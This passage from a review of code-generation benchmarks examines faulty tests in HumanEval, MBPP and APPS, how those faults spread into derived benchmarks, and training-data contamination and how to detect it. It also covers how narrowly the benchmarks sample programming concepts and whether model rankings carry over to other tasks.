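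The percentages do not apply to every model. The AlphaCode team let a 1-billion-parameter model make up to 10,000 attempts per APPS problem and 200 per HumanEval problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass. Other evidence suggests lower rates for HumanEval. About 14% of the GPT-4 programs that passed HumanEval failed HumanEval+. The manual check that found 19 wrong programs implies a rate of about 4%, if each of the six models wrote one program per problem. However, a manual check may miss mistakes that thousands of tests would catch.

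The CodeContests team made new tests by altering existing inputs and kept those on which 30 correct human solutions gave the same output, which is safer than relying on one reference solution. *TACO* (2023), a later collection that includes APPS problems, also raised the average number of tests per problem to more than 200. It reports that most APPS problems had only the one or two sets of tests in their descriptions.

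In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) cleaned APPS differently because they wanted to train on it. They found that some problems lacked inputs, outputs or solutions, and that some reference solutions did not run or gave the wrong output. To produce APPS+, they removed many of these problems and corrected some expected answers after rereading the descriptions.

APPS+ fixes broken problems, but it averages only three tests per problem, so many wrong programs could still pass. A model trained on test results will be rewarded for those programs too. In one example from APPS, a test input runs only 75% of the reference solution's code, so that test would miss a mistake in the rest.

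APPS+ also contains a different mix of problems. Only 586 of its 7,456 problems are at competition level, compared with 1,000 in the test half of APPS alone. A change in score between APPS and APPS+ could therefore reflect easier problems as well as better data.

### How faults spread

A derived benchmark usually keeps the original descriptions, solutions and tests, including their faults. Koohestani and colleagues examined the HumanEval family and found that versions in other programming languages had duplicated the faults in the original problems.

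*CodeGeeX* (2023) introduced HumanEval-X, which contains hand-written versions of all 164 HumanEval problems in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) tested those problems more thoroughly and corrected 30 to 50 reference solutions in each of C++, Java and JavaScript. That is 18–30% of the problems, more than the 11% that Liu, Xia and colleagues found faulty in Python. The two teams may have used different standards, and rewriting the solutions in other languages may have added errors.

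*Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) extends HumanEval-X to 25 languages as HumanEval-X++. A fault in HumanEval can pass to HumanEval-X and then to HumanEval-X++ unless someone corrects it.

Translating a benchmark into another programming language can introduce new faults. *SwiftEval* (2025) reports critical errors in about 10% of the MBPP problems that *MultiPL-E* had translated into Swift. The errors involved tuples, a way of grouping values.

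Some creators of derived benchmarks know about the risk. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022), which describes a translated version of MBPP, notes that its method assumes the original tests are correct and thorough. It considers using the reference solutions to generate more tests, but says those solutions may be only partly correct.

Many studies use these problems, so one fault can affect a large part of the literature. A study that also uses a benchmark derived from them may seem to confirm its result independently when both benchmarks contain the same mistake.

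Even repaired benchmarks need further repairs. EvalPlus's release notes list later corrections to HumanEval+'s tests, prompts, input rules and reference solutions, so researchers need to report which version they used.

Newer benchmarks are not necessarily more reliable. Cao and colleagues found that 85% of the 672 code benchmarks they examined did not ensure reliable scoring through measures such as checking how much of the code the tests run.

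### When faults change a ranking

If a fault raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between models remain correct. Let e be the share of problems on which a model's wrong program passes, minus the share on which its right program fails. For two models:

```
observed lead = true lead + (e1 − e2)
```

Test errors reverse the ranking of two models only if they favor the weaker model by more than the true lead. GPT-4's score fell 12.2 points on HumanEval+ and Phind's fell 4.2, so GPT-4's lead shrank from 17.1 points to 9.1. The original tests exaggerated the lead but ranked the two models correctly.

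Koohestani and colleagues tested ten models, which form 45 pairs. Eleven pairs changed order between HumanEval and HumanEval+. Six of these involved CodeQwen1.5, whose scores are hard to explain, and in the other five the models were less than 5 points apart on HumanEval. Only one pair changed order on the 100 revised MBPP problems. Rankings therefore seem fairly reliable when the gap between models is large, but a lead of a few points may depend on which tests a study uses.

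Comparisons between methods may be more vulnerable, because the faults affect some methods directly. A method that uses the examples in a description to filter programs will discard correct ones on task 47. A method that uses MBPP's visible tests will gain whenever those tests pass a wrong program, and one that makes many attempts has more chances to find such a program. These effects follow from how the benchmarks work, but neither Liu, Xia and colleagues nor Koohestani and colleagues compared such methods before and after the repairs.

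Researchers can check for this problem without generating any more code. EvalPlus scores the same programs on both the original and the extended tests, so a study can report whether its ranking holds on both.

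## Test problems in training data

Contamination means that benchmark problems or their solutions, exact or reworded, are in a model's training data. This has happened with all three benchmarks, and models tend to do better on problems they trained on. Estimates of how much of HumanEval is in one well-known collection of code range from 2% to 19% because researchers search in different ways. Contamination distorts rankings mainly when some models trained on far more test problems than others, and a November 2026 test of four company models found such a difference. Most of the earlier evidence comes from academic studies of open models, since companies rarely publish their training data.

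### How the problems get in

The simplest way for test problems to enter training data is through copying. Every team that reuses a public benchmark may post another copy of it, and developers collect training code from the same sites. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues at Cohere, a company that builds language models, searched GitHub for each HumanEval prompt. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were exact copies.

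APPS problems can also leak into training data through solutions that people post online after practising on the original competition websites, and deleting all copies of APPS would not remove these solutions. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. The sources that matched APPS problems included 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names.

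Reworded test problems are harder to spot than exact copies. HumanEval includes a function called `sum_to_n`, which adds the numbers from 1 to n. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found the same exercise in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples, with different wording and a loop instead of a one-line solution. They found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca.

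An OpenAI model generated the CodeAlpaca dataset. The model may have repeated problems from its own training data, or it may have produced the same problems independently, since the number of distinct short programming exercises is limited. Either way, such synthetic data can raise benchmark scores without making a model better at other tasks. When Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset, to the training of a Cohere model, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on a new set of harder problems did not change.

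Customers may also leak problems by running a benchmark through a company's online service, if the company later trains on a sample of their requests. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial model HumanEval prompts that left out important details, and it still produced the exact reference solution. This suggests that the model had memorised the problem, but it doesn't show how the problem reached the training data.

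A benchmark can influence a model even if none of its problems are in the training data. Developers try many training settings and save many versions of a model. If they keep the version with the best HumanEval score, they partly select for luck on those 164 problems. For example, if ten versions are equally good but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Matton and colleagues compare this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They did not measure how common the practice is, and searching the training data could not reveal it.

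### Searching the training data

The usual check is to search the training data for text shared with the test problems. OpenAI counted a run of 13 shared words as contamination for GPT-3 and a run of 50 shared characters for GPT-4. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) was stricter, counting only exact matches of the whole prompt, and found only one HumanEval problem and no MBPP test problems in its training data.

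Checks for shared words are fast but miss reworded problems. Yang and colleagues tested a rule based on ten shared words, which found every exact copy of a HumanEval problem but none of the reworded ones. They then built a method that finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test problem and uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same problem. It identified nearly all the reworded versions, including translations into C and JavaScript. The test was fairly easy, though, because the non-matching pairs were random.

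Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched training data for programs that resemble the reference solutions. Their software compares the text of each solution with every stretch of code in a training file, moving one character at a time. It then runs the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores variable names. The final similarity is the higher of the text and structure scores.

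Both scores are useful because each misses some copies. One training file contained an MBPP solution with most lines commented out. Its text score was 91 out of 100, but its structure score was 0 because Dolos ignores comments. In another case, the variable names differed, so the structure score (93) was higher than the text score (79).

Comparing programs by structure can also mislead. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more. It got a perfect structure score when compared with a program that counts values of zero or less, so Riddell and colleagues classed the problem as seen. Their method can also miss a leak, because a correct solution written differently may not resemble the reference.

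The table compares results for several training datasets. The Pile is a large open collection of text and code. StarCoder's developers drew their training data from The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub.

| Training data | Study | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (GitHub part) | Riddell and colleagues | 12.2% | 3.6% | – |
| The Stack (Python part) | Riddell and colleagues | 18.9% | 20.8% | – |
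| The Stack (small sample) | Yang and colleagues | 18.9% | – | – |
| StarCoder's data (small sample) | Yang and colleagues | 15.9% | – | – |
| StarCoder's data (Python part) | Zhou and colleagues | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

For APPS, Zhou and colleagues print 10.8%, but they found 108 leaked problems out of 10,000, which is 1.1%.

Their figures are much lower than the others, even though the training data are largely the same. They found 3 leaked HumanEval problems, while Riddell and colleagues found 31, probably because their software compared each benchmark problem with a whole training file and flagged only pairs with at least 70% similarity. It would therefore miss a short function copied into a long file. People then checked every flagged pair, which removed false matches but could not recover missed copies. The true share of HumanEval in this data is therefore probably above 1.8%, and may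 be below 18.9% if many of the structural matches are coincidences.

StarCoder's developers had already tried to remove HumanEval and MBPP from the data by deleting exact matches. Companies that keep their training data secret face the same difficulty, but outsiders can't check the result. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval was contaminated in its report on GPT-4.

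### Testing without the training data

When the training data are secret, researchers have to infer leakage from a model's behaviour. One method assumes that a model is more confident about text it trained on. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 1,300 examples, half of which they knew had leaked. Of the examples that StarCoder models were most confident about, usually only 40% to 50% had leaked, so the method did no better than guessing.

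*Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) detects test problems in a model's training data by combining several clues, including whether the model's program is correct and how closely it resembles the reference solution. The method beat eight earlier ones in most tests on eight code benchmarks, and it detected APPS problems already known to be in StarCoder's training data.

Results from leakage detection tools need to be checked against known leaks before anyone relies on them. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder benchmark, reports that one such tool flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test set, three times the highest figure in the table above.

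### How much leakage raises scores

The effect on a score depends on how many problems leaked and how much the model gains from each. Let s be the leaked share of a benchmark, a the model's score on the leaked problems, and b the score it would have had on them without the leak. Then:

```
inflation = s × (a − b)
```

Nobody can observe b directly, so researchers usually substitute the model's score on the problems that did not leak. Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase, the largest of the StarCoder models they tested, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems in its training data and 33.8% of the rest. With s = 0.208, the inflation is 0.208 × 37.4, or 7.8 points. This is the same as the fall in the score after removing the leaked problems:

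| Model | MBPP, all | MBPP, leaked removed | HumanEval, all | HumanEval, leaked removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase (15.5 billion parameters) | 41.6% | 33.8% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL (16 billion) | 19.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 17.8% | 17.0% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

These drops would overstate the effect of leakage if the leaked problems were easier than the others, which is plausible because simple functions are more likely to appear in ordinary code. Riddell and colleagues checked this with CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile instead of The Stack. It solved only 11.5% of the 104 MBPP problems that had leaked to StarCoderBase, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. The leaked problems were therefore not generally easier, and StarCoderBase's advantage on them probably came from its training data.

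The same check is less convincing elsewhere. Of the 20 HumanEval problems in the Pile, 16 were also in The Stack, so models trained on one dataset are not a clean comparison for models trained on the other. StarCoderBase scored 55.6% on the 18 MBPP problems that had leaked into the Pile and 41.1% on the rest. Only two of the 18 were in its own training data, so the 18 may be easier problems.

Leakage had a tiny effect on the overall APPS score in the one study that measured it. Zhou and colleagues found that a StarCoder model with 7 billion parameters solved 4.4% of leaked test problems in one attempt, compared with 0.9% of the others. Those percentages would fit 45 leaked problems, six of which the model solved once each in three attempts. With 45 leaked problems out of 5,000, leakage would raise the APPS score by only 0.03 points, even if it caused the whole difference.

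Yang and colleagues deliberately trained CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on reworded HumanEval problems. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% they report for GPT-4. Training on solutions translated into C raised the score to 48.2%. This is close to a worst case, because ordinary training data contain relatively few test problems among millions of other files. But it shows that training data could pass the usual text checks and still badly inflate a model's score.

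### Altered problems

A model that has memorised an answer should do worse when the problem is changed slightly. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) used GPT-4 to turn HumanEval problems into a new set called EvoEval and checked the new problems by hand. They tested 51 models on five kinds of changed problem, and scores fell by an average of 39.4% relative to HumanEval.

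Most of that fall is weak evidence of contamination, because many of the new problems are meant to be harder. Scores fell by 78.1% on problems that combine two old ones and by 58.7% on problems with extra requirements. The most informative set changes each original problem slightly, in a way that should leave the difficulty about the same. For example, a function that counts the vowels in a string has to count only the lower-case ones. On 100 such problems, scores were 24.0% lower than on the 100 originals.

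Memorisation could explain this mistake, but a model could also make it without having trained on HumanEval. Counting all the vowels is a common exercise, so a model might solve that familiar version instead of the altered one. GPT-4's changes to the problems may also have made some of them slightly harder.

Xia and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing the task. Scores fell by only 3% to 4% for models trained to follow instructions and rose slightly for models without that training. These small changes don't establish that there was little contamination. Yang and colleagues found that what a model learns from one wording can carry over to another, so rewording alone may not expose a memorised solution.

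A stronger design compares altered problems of different ages. *AlgoBench* (2026) does this with problems published from 2020 to 2024:

| GPT-4o's score | 2020 problems | 2024 problems | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 82.4% | 63.8% | 18.6 points |
| Altered problems | 44.2% | 40.7% | 3.5 points |

The second row is calculated from the published gaps of 38.2 and 23.1 points. GPT-4o's score on the altered versions hardly changed between older and newer problems, which suggests that the newer problems were not simply harder. The difference between the two gaps, about 15 points, is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much more GPT-4o benefited from memory on the older problems. The remaining gap of 23.1 points probably comes mostly from the alterations, since GPT-4o's stated training cutoff was in late 2023. *AlgoBench* calls the whole gap a contamination gap, which overstates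 the role of memory.

### LiveCodeBench

Researchers can also use new problems instead of altering old ones. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from regular contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its contest date. A fair test of a model uses only problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data end.

The mid-2024 version of LiveCodeBench has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. Nearly all come from AtCoder (267) and LeetCode (235). Jain and colleagues left out problems with pictures, problems with several acceptable answers and the hardest contest problems. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. Besides code writing, LiveCodeBench tests whether models can repair a faulty program, predict what a program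 will return, and work out the right output for a test from the problem description.

Sorting problems by publication date revealed sudden drops in models' scores. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 but 28.3% of later ones.

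These monthly scores are noisy. Each is based on only about 18 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly 12 points. But DeepSeek's drop is far larger than that, and two other results suggest that the later problems were not simply harder. GPT-4-Turbo, whose training data ended before the first of these contests, showed no similar drop, and all models' scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. The most likely explanation is that LeetCode problems and solutions had entered DeepSeek's training data.

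Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can suggest memorisation where there was none. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because they knew more about events close to their cutoffs. This is probably a smaller problem for code, because algorithms do not go out of date as news does. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff or comparing the model with one that could not have seen the answers. GPT-4-Turbo serves informally as that comparison model in LiveCodeBench.

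### Good on HumanEval, poor on newer problems

Jain and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.72 between scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and scores on HumanEval+. Companies' closed models and open base models did about equally well on both, but many open models fine-tuned on instructions did much better on HumanEval+. One of these, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems.

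Greater difficulty can't fully explain this pattern, because it should have lowered the base models' scores too. The difference in format is a better alternative explanation. Each HumanEval problem requires a single function, while 103 of the 182 easy LiveCodeBench problems come from AtCoder or Codeforces and require a whole program that reads its input as text. Developers of open models often use synthetic exercises for the additional training, and if most of those exercises involve writing a single function, the models would improve more on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench even without leaked problems.

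Jain and colleagues suggest that these models are overfitting to HumanEval and that their training data may lack variety. The comparison cannot distinguish between copied problems, similar exercises and selection by benchmark score as causes. In all three cases, a high HumanEval score from such a model is weak evidence of how well it would do on other programming problems.

Matton and colleagues had experienced programmers write 161 new Python problems, called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). All 28 models scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, by up to 43 points. But the programmers were told to write problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve, so the difficulty of the problems would have lowered scores even without contamination.

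### The present state of LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench protects against leakage only while someone keeps adding problems. Its latest release, version 6, has 1,055 problems and stops in April 2025, according to Kadam. It therefore has no unseen problems for models with later training cutoffs. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still tests models on a recent part of version 6 to reduce the risk of overlap. That works only if the chosen period begins after the model's cutoff.

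LiveCodeBench Pro, a successor with harder problems, added new ones every quarter, but its last public set covers July to September 2025. To test a 2026 model on unseen problems, researchers would have to apply the same procedure to later contests themselves. Kadam lists two benchmarks that still add tasks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, but both use repository-level tasks, which measure a different skill from writing short programs.

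### Leakage in current models

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tests four base models from Chinese companies. Each model is given a few solved examples and a test problem, then allowed to continue writing after its answer. After solving HumanEval's problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble".

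A problem counts as leaked only if the model reproduces both the full description and the full reference solution, apart from capital letters and spacing:

| Base model (company) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
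| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This rule produces almost no false alarms but can miss many leaks, since a model may have trained on a problem without reciting it word for word. The low figures for HumanEval+ are an example. Most of its problem descriptions are the same as HumanEval's, but its reference solutions are new, so reciting the old solution does not count as a leak.

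*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates each score with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, and its average over 20 benchmarks, most of them not about code, falls from 85.2% to 68.6%. It moves from first to last among the four models.

These adjusted scores are a worst case, because a model gets no credit for a leaked problem that it could have solved anyway. ERNIE's score of 3.66% is 6 of HumanEval's 164 problems, which is every problem that had not leaked. MiMo's adjusted score of 25.76% likewise implies that it solved nearly all the problems it did not recite. The results show that the two models memorised much of HumanEval, but not that they would have failed it otherwise, and HumanEval can't settle that question because their scores are so close to the maximum.

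### What leakage does to rankings

Leaked problems, like faulty tests, can change a ranking only if they help some models more than others. Riddell and colleagues found that removing leaked problems did not change the order of their three models, although StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP shrank from 23.8 points to 16.8. They caution that three models are too few for a general conclusion. They removed different problems for models with different training data, so the adjusted scores are not strictly comparable.

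Matton and colleagues disagree, because models changed rank between HumanEval and LBPP. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from eighth to fourteenth. But scores on the two sets were strongly correlated, and some of the rank changes reflect small differences in score. Only 6 points separate eighth place from fourteenth on LBPP, and at those scores each model's standard error is nearly 4 points. Mistral Large's fall is harder to dismiss, since it led GPT-4o by 2 points on HumanEval and trailed it by 13 on LBPP, although GPT-4o may just be better at hard problems.

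The 2026 base models are much less likely to have gained equally from leaked problems, because the share of HumanEval that leaked into their training data ranges from 6.7% to 96.3%. A ranking of models with such different exposure needs to be supported by results on problems that none of them could have trained on.

Many academic studies compare methods on a single model, so every method starts with the same leaked problems. This removes one source of bias, but leakage can still affect some methods more than others. For example, a method that rewrites the task description might make a memorised answer harder for the model to recall, and would then look worse than it is.

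## What the problems cover and whether results carry over

HumanEval and MBPP would be narrow tests even for a model that had never seen them, because nearly four-fifths of their problems mainly require basic Python. Scores usually fall on harder or more varied problems. Model rankings carry over better, especially when the models differ greatly in strength. Gains from prompting and multi-agent methods are less reliable, and several shrink or disappear on other tasks or with stronger models. Most of the evidence comes from academic studies, and much of it concerns models from 2023 and 2024.

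### Concepts and difficulty

For the PythonSaga study, Yadav and colleagues took 38 programming concepts from three coding-practice websites and divided them into basic, intermediate and advanced. The five postgraduate volunteers who rated the difficulty of HumanEval and a sample of MBPP also labelled each problem with the one concept they thought mattered most in solving it. All five had at least three years of experience in Python and competitive programming, and they worked without internet access or a time limit.

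| | HumanEval | MBPP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Five most common concepts | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| All basic concepts | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Intermediate concepts | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Advanced concepts | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Judged easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |

The five most common concepts are mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts never appear, including trees, graphs, linked lists, backtracking and object-oriented programming. A separate analysis in *MHPP* also found that MBPP is lopsided, with 77% of its problems about mathematics or lists.

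Volunteers chose only one main concept per problem, so a concept that "never appeared" may still be a secondary one in some problems. The difficulty ratings are also subjective. All five volunteers agreed on only about 40% of the problems in each set, and people who practise for programming contests may find more problems easy than other programmers would.

The list of concepts has its own bias, because it comes from websites that prepare people for contests and job interviews. It includes maximum flow, a specialised graph problem, but not databases or web requests. A benchmark without maximum flow could still represent ordinary programming well, but the lack of classes is a more serious gap because they are common in real Python projects.

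APPS probably covers more of the missing algorithms. Four-fifths of its test problems are at interview or competition level, and such problems tend to test algorithm design. But Yadav and colleagues did not label APPS, so its coverage can't be compared directly with the figures above. APPS is also unlikely to make up for the lack of problems on classes, since a contest program only has to print the right answer.

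### How the mix of problems sets the score

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on how many problems of each kind the benchmark contains. Suppose a model solves 95% of basic problems, 70% of intermediate ones and 40% of advanced ones. These rates are invented, but the HumanEval shares come from the table above:

```
HumanEval's mix:  0.787 × 95% + 0.202 × 70% + 0.011 × 40% ≈ 89%
Equal mix:        (95% + 70% + 40%) / 3                   ≈ 68%
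```

The mix can also hide differences between models. A second model that solves 90%, 85% and 80% of the three kinds of problem would also score 89% on HumanEval's mix, but 85% on the equal mix. The two models would tie on HumanEval despite being 17 points apart on the equal mix.

If the mix matters this much, reweighting results from old benchmarks should predict a score on a new one. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks. Its software estimates how typical each old task description is of the new benchmark and of the old one. The first estimate divided by the second is the problem's weight, and the weighted average of the old results is the prediction. The predicted pass@1 was off by 2.15% on average.

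This supports the idea that results can carry over once the mix of tasks is taken into account, at least within one family of models. But the method works only if every kind of task in the new benchmark also occurs in the old one. If HumanEval has no graph problems, no weighting of its problems can predict how a model handles graphs.

PythonSaga's own benchmark shows that the mix of concepts sometimes explains a low score poorly. Yadav and colleagues wrote 185 problems, five for each concept (so 37 concepts, not 38), and GPT-4 scored only 12.4% on them with one attempt. Advanced concepts are unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4 also struggled with the basic problems. Within 20 attempts, it solved 42.3% of the basic problems, 46.6% of the intermediate ones and 32.8% of the advanced ones.

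The wording and the tests are more likely causes. Yadav and colleagues turned each problem into a short story. The example they print includes an instruction to take input from the user, but its tests pass the input directly to a function. A program that followed this instruction would wait for input that never came. One of the printed tests also has "No, it is possible" as its expected output, where the reference solution returns "No, it is not possible".

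These may be isolated mistakes, but it is also suspicious that none of the 16 models solved any problems on basic data structures, recursion or hashing. Basic data structures are among the most common concepts in HumanEval, and several of the same models did well on that benchmark.

### Libraries and domains

Real programs rely heavily on code that other people have written. BigCodeBench, released in June 2024, tests whether models can use such code, with 1,140 Python tasks that require calls to many different libraries. According to *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), GPT-4 and 20 human experts built the benchmark together. Shi and colleagues cite it as an example of how expensive benchmarks have become, since it needed more than 5,000 manually created tests.

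Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DOMAINEVAL*, took a different approach and had models write the kind of code found inside libraries. Their software collected functions from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, matched them with the projects' own tests, and removed the body of each function. A language model wrote the task descriptions. The result was 2,454 tasks in six domains, which they gave to 12 models with one attempt each:

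| Domain | Tasks | Average score | Rank correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,705 | 82.4% | – |
| Network | 256 | 61.6% | 0.63 |
| Basic operations | 107 | 59.3% | 0.66 |
| Visualisation | 186 | 46.7% | 0.80 |
| System | 100 | 37.5% | 0.48 |
| Cryptography | 100 | 33.1% | 0.68 |

The average is 53.4% if each domain counts equally, as in the paper, but 72.7% if each task counts equally, so the mix of domains changes the score by about 19 points.

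All 12 models did best on computation and worst on either cryptography or system code. Computation tasks had the longest reference code, so length does not explain this. Familiarity may explain it, since many computation tasks come from famous libraries such as NumPy and pandas, whose source code the models have probably seen many times.

Some of the mistakes involve knowledge that short exercises rarely test. In a task about attacking RSA encryption, GPT-4o-mini computed the square root of an enormous integer with a method that works for small numbers but causes an overflow error for large ones. Another task required models to read the output of a Linux command that reports free memory. Several did not account for how the output changes with the computer's language settings, and none of the 12 models passed.

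A domain can also look easy or hard depending on the task. Zhu and colleagues point out that models did well on cryptography in BigCodeBench because they only had to call existing functions, whereas in DOMAINEVAL they had to write such functions themselves.

The last column of the table compares the 12 models' rankings in each domain, based on the published scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The match is weakest for system code, where Phi-3-medium ranked third despite ranking last on computation. With only 12 models and 100 system tasks, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Zhu and colleagues do not report a rank correlation with HumanEval.

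### Adding complexity to HumanEval

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared the complexity of benchmark programs with that of real code. They counted seven features, including branches, nested loops, calls to outside libraries and links between classes. They divided each count by the average for real classes that had needed changes, capped the result at 1, and averaged the seven. HumanEval's programs scored 0.04, while those in ClassEval, a benchmark of whole classes, scored 0.16.

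The tool GeneBench makes benchmark programs more complex without changing what they do. It applies small rewrites, such as moving a step into another file or running it in a separate thread. It discards versions that fail the original tests or become too hard to read, then keeps rewriting the best remaining ones for up to an hour. This raised HumanEval's complexity score from 0.04 to 0.16, which equals ClassEval's score before any rewriting and is still far below that of real code.

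GeneBench uses HumanEval to test bug repair rather than writing code from a description. The model receives the problem description, some tests and a faulty program to fix. The average score of 13 models fell from 66.4% with the original programs to 45.3% with the complex versions.

| Model | Original programs | Complex programs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.0% |
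| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 58.5% | 50.0% |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores across all 13 models is 0.86. The same three models stayed on top, but o4-mini dropped from first to third, so the original HumanEval would have been good for identifying strong models but not for picking the best one.

Some of the added complexity is artificial. One rewritten program runs a statistical test on made-up numbers and never uses the result. GeneBench may therefore partly measure whether a model can ignore clutter, which is useful but different from managing complexity that a program needs.

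Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand also tested the models on 94 real bugs from SWE-bench. They argue that GeneBench is realistic because its average scores are closer to the 17.6% average on these bugs than scores on the original programs are. Averages can be similar for unrelated reasons, so the order of the models is a better check. Among the 11 models left after excluding two that failed to produce valid repairs for the real bugs, the rank correlation with results on those bugs is 0.56 for the original HumanEval programs and 0.68 for the complex ones. That is a small improvement, and 11 models are too few to be sure it is real.

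### When rankings agree

Several comparisons suggest that HumanEval measures something more general than skill at its own exercises:

- *MHPP* contains 210 new Python problems, written to be harder and more varied than HumanEval's. GPT-4o's score fell from 91.0% on HumanEval to 51.1%, but across models the scores on the two benchmarks were closely correlated, as with Matton and colleagues' LBPP.
- *TestGenEval* (2024) asks models to write tests for real software projects. Its results correlated better with HumanEval than with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or even with TestEval, another benchmark for writing tests. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions, with higher HumanEval scores than the overall pattern would predict.

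On newer problems, models that do well at one coding task also tend to do well at related ones. Jain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between scores for writing programs and scores for predicting what a given program will return. Some rankings still reversed between tasks. For example, Mistral Large was worse than Claude 3 Sonnet at writing and repairing code but better at the other two tasks in LiveCodeBench.

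Other comparisons show weaker agreement, such as the correlation of 0.72 between HumanEval+ and the easy LiveCodeBench problems. *BigCodeArena* (2025) ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers and can run the code. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench's, which the paper attributes to BigCodeBench testing only Python. But votes can also reflect appearance or explanations, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, which also uses votes, was only 0.68. The 0.68 is probably a fairer comparison for the 0.43 than a perfect correlation of 1.

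The choice of models explains much of the apparent conflict. Scores on *MHPP* range from about 5% to 51%, and almost any programming test would rank the weakest of those models below the strongest. Correlations are usually lower among models of similar strength, where small differences and chance can change the order. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 scored close to GPT-4o on HumanEval but trailed it by 9 points on *MHPP*. So a high correlation across many models doesn't justify choosing between two good ones by their HumanEval scores.

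### Multi-agent methods on easy and hard problems

Research on methods needs stronger agreement between benchmarks, because a new prompt or team of agents may improve a score by only a few points. The improvement is useful in general only if it also appears on other problems.

*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) compares several ways of organising agents on HumanEval, MBPP+ and the competition problems in CodeContests. The voting method generates five answers and chooses one based on agreement among them.

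| Method | HumanEval | MBPP+ | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% | 84.2% | 6.8% |
| Voting among five answers | 100% | 84.9% | 19.8% |
| DyLAN | 100% | 82.5% | 18.9% |
| AgentNet | 100% | 88.7% | 10.2% |
| EvoMem | 100% | 88.5% | 2.7% |
| MemCollab | 100% | 87.0% | 8.4% |

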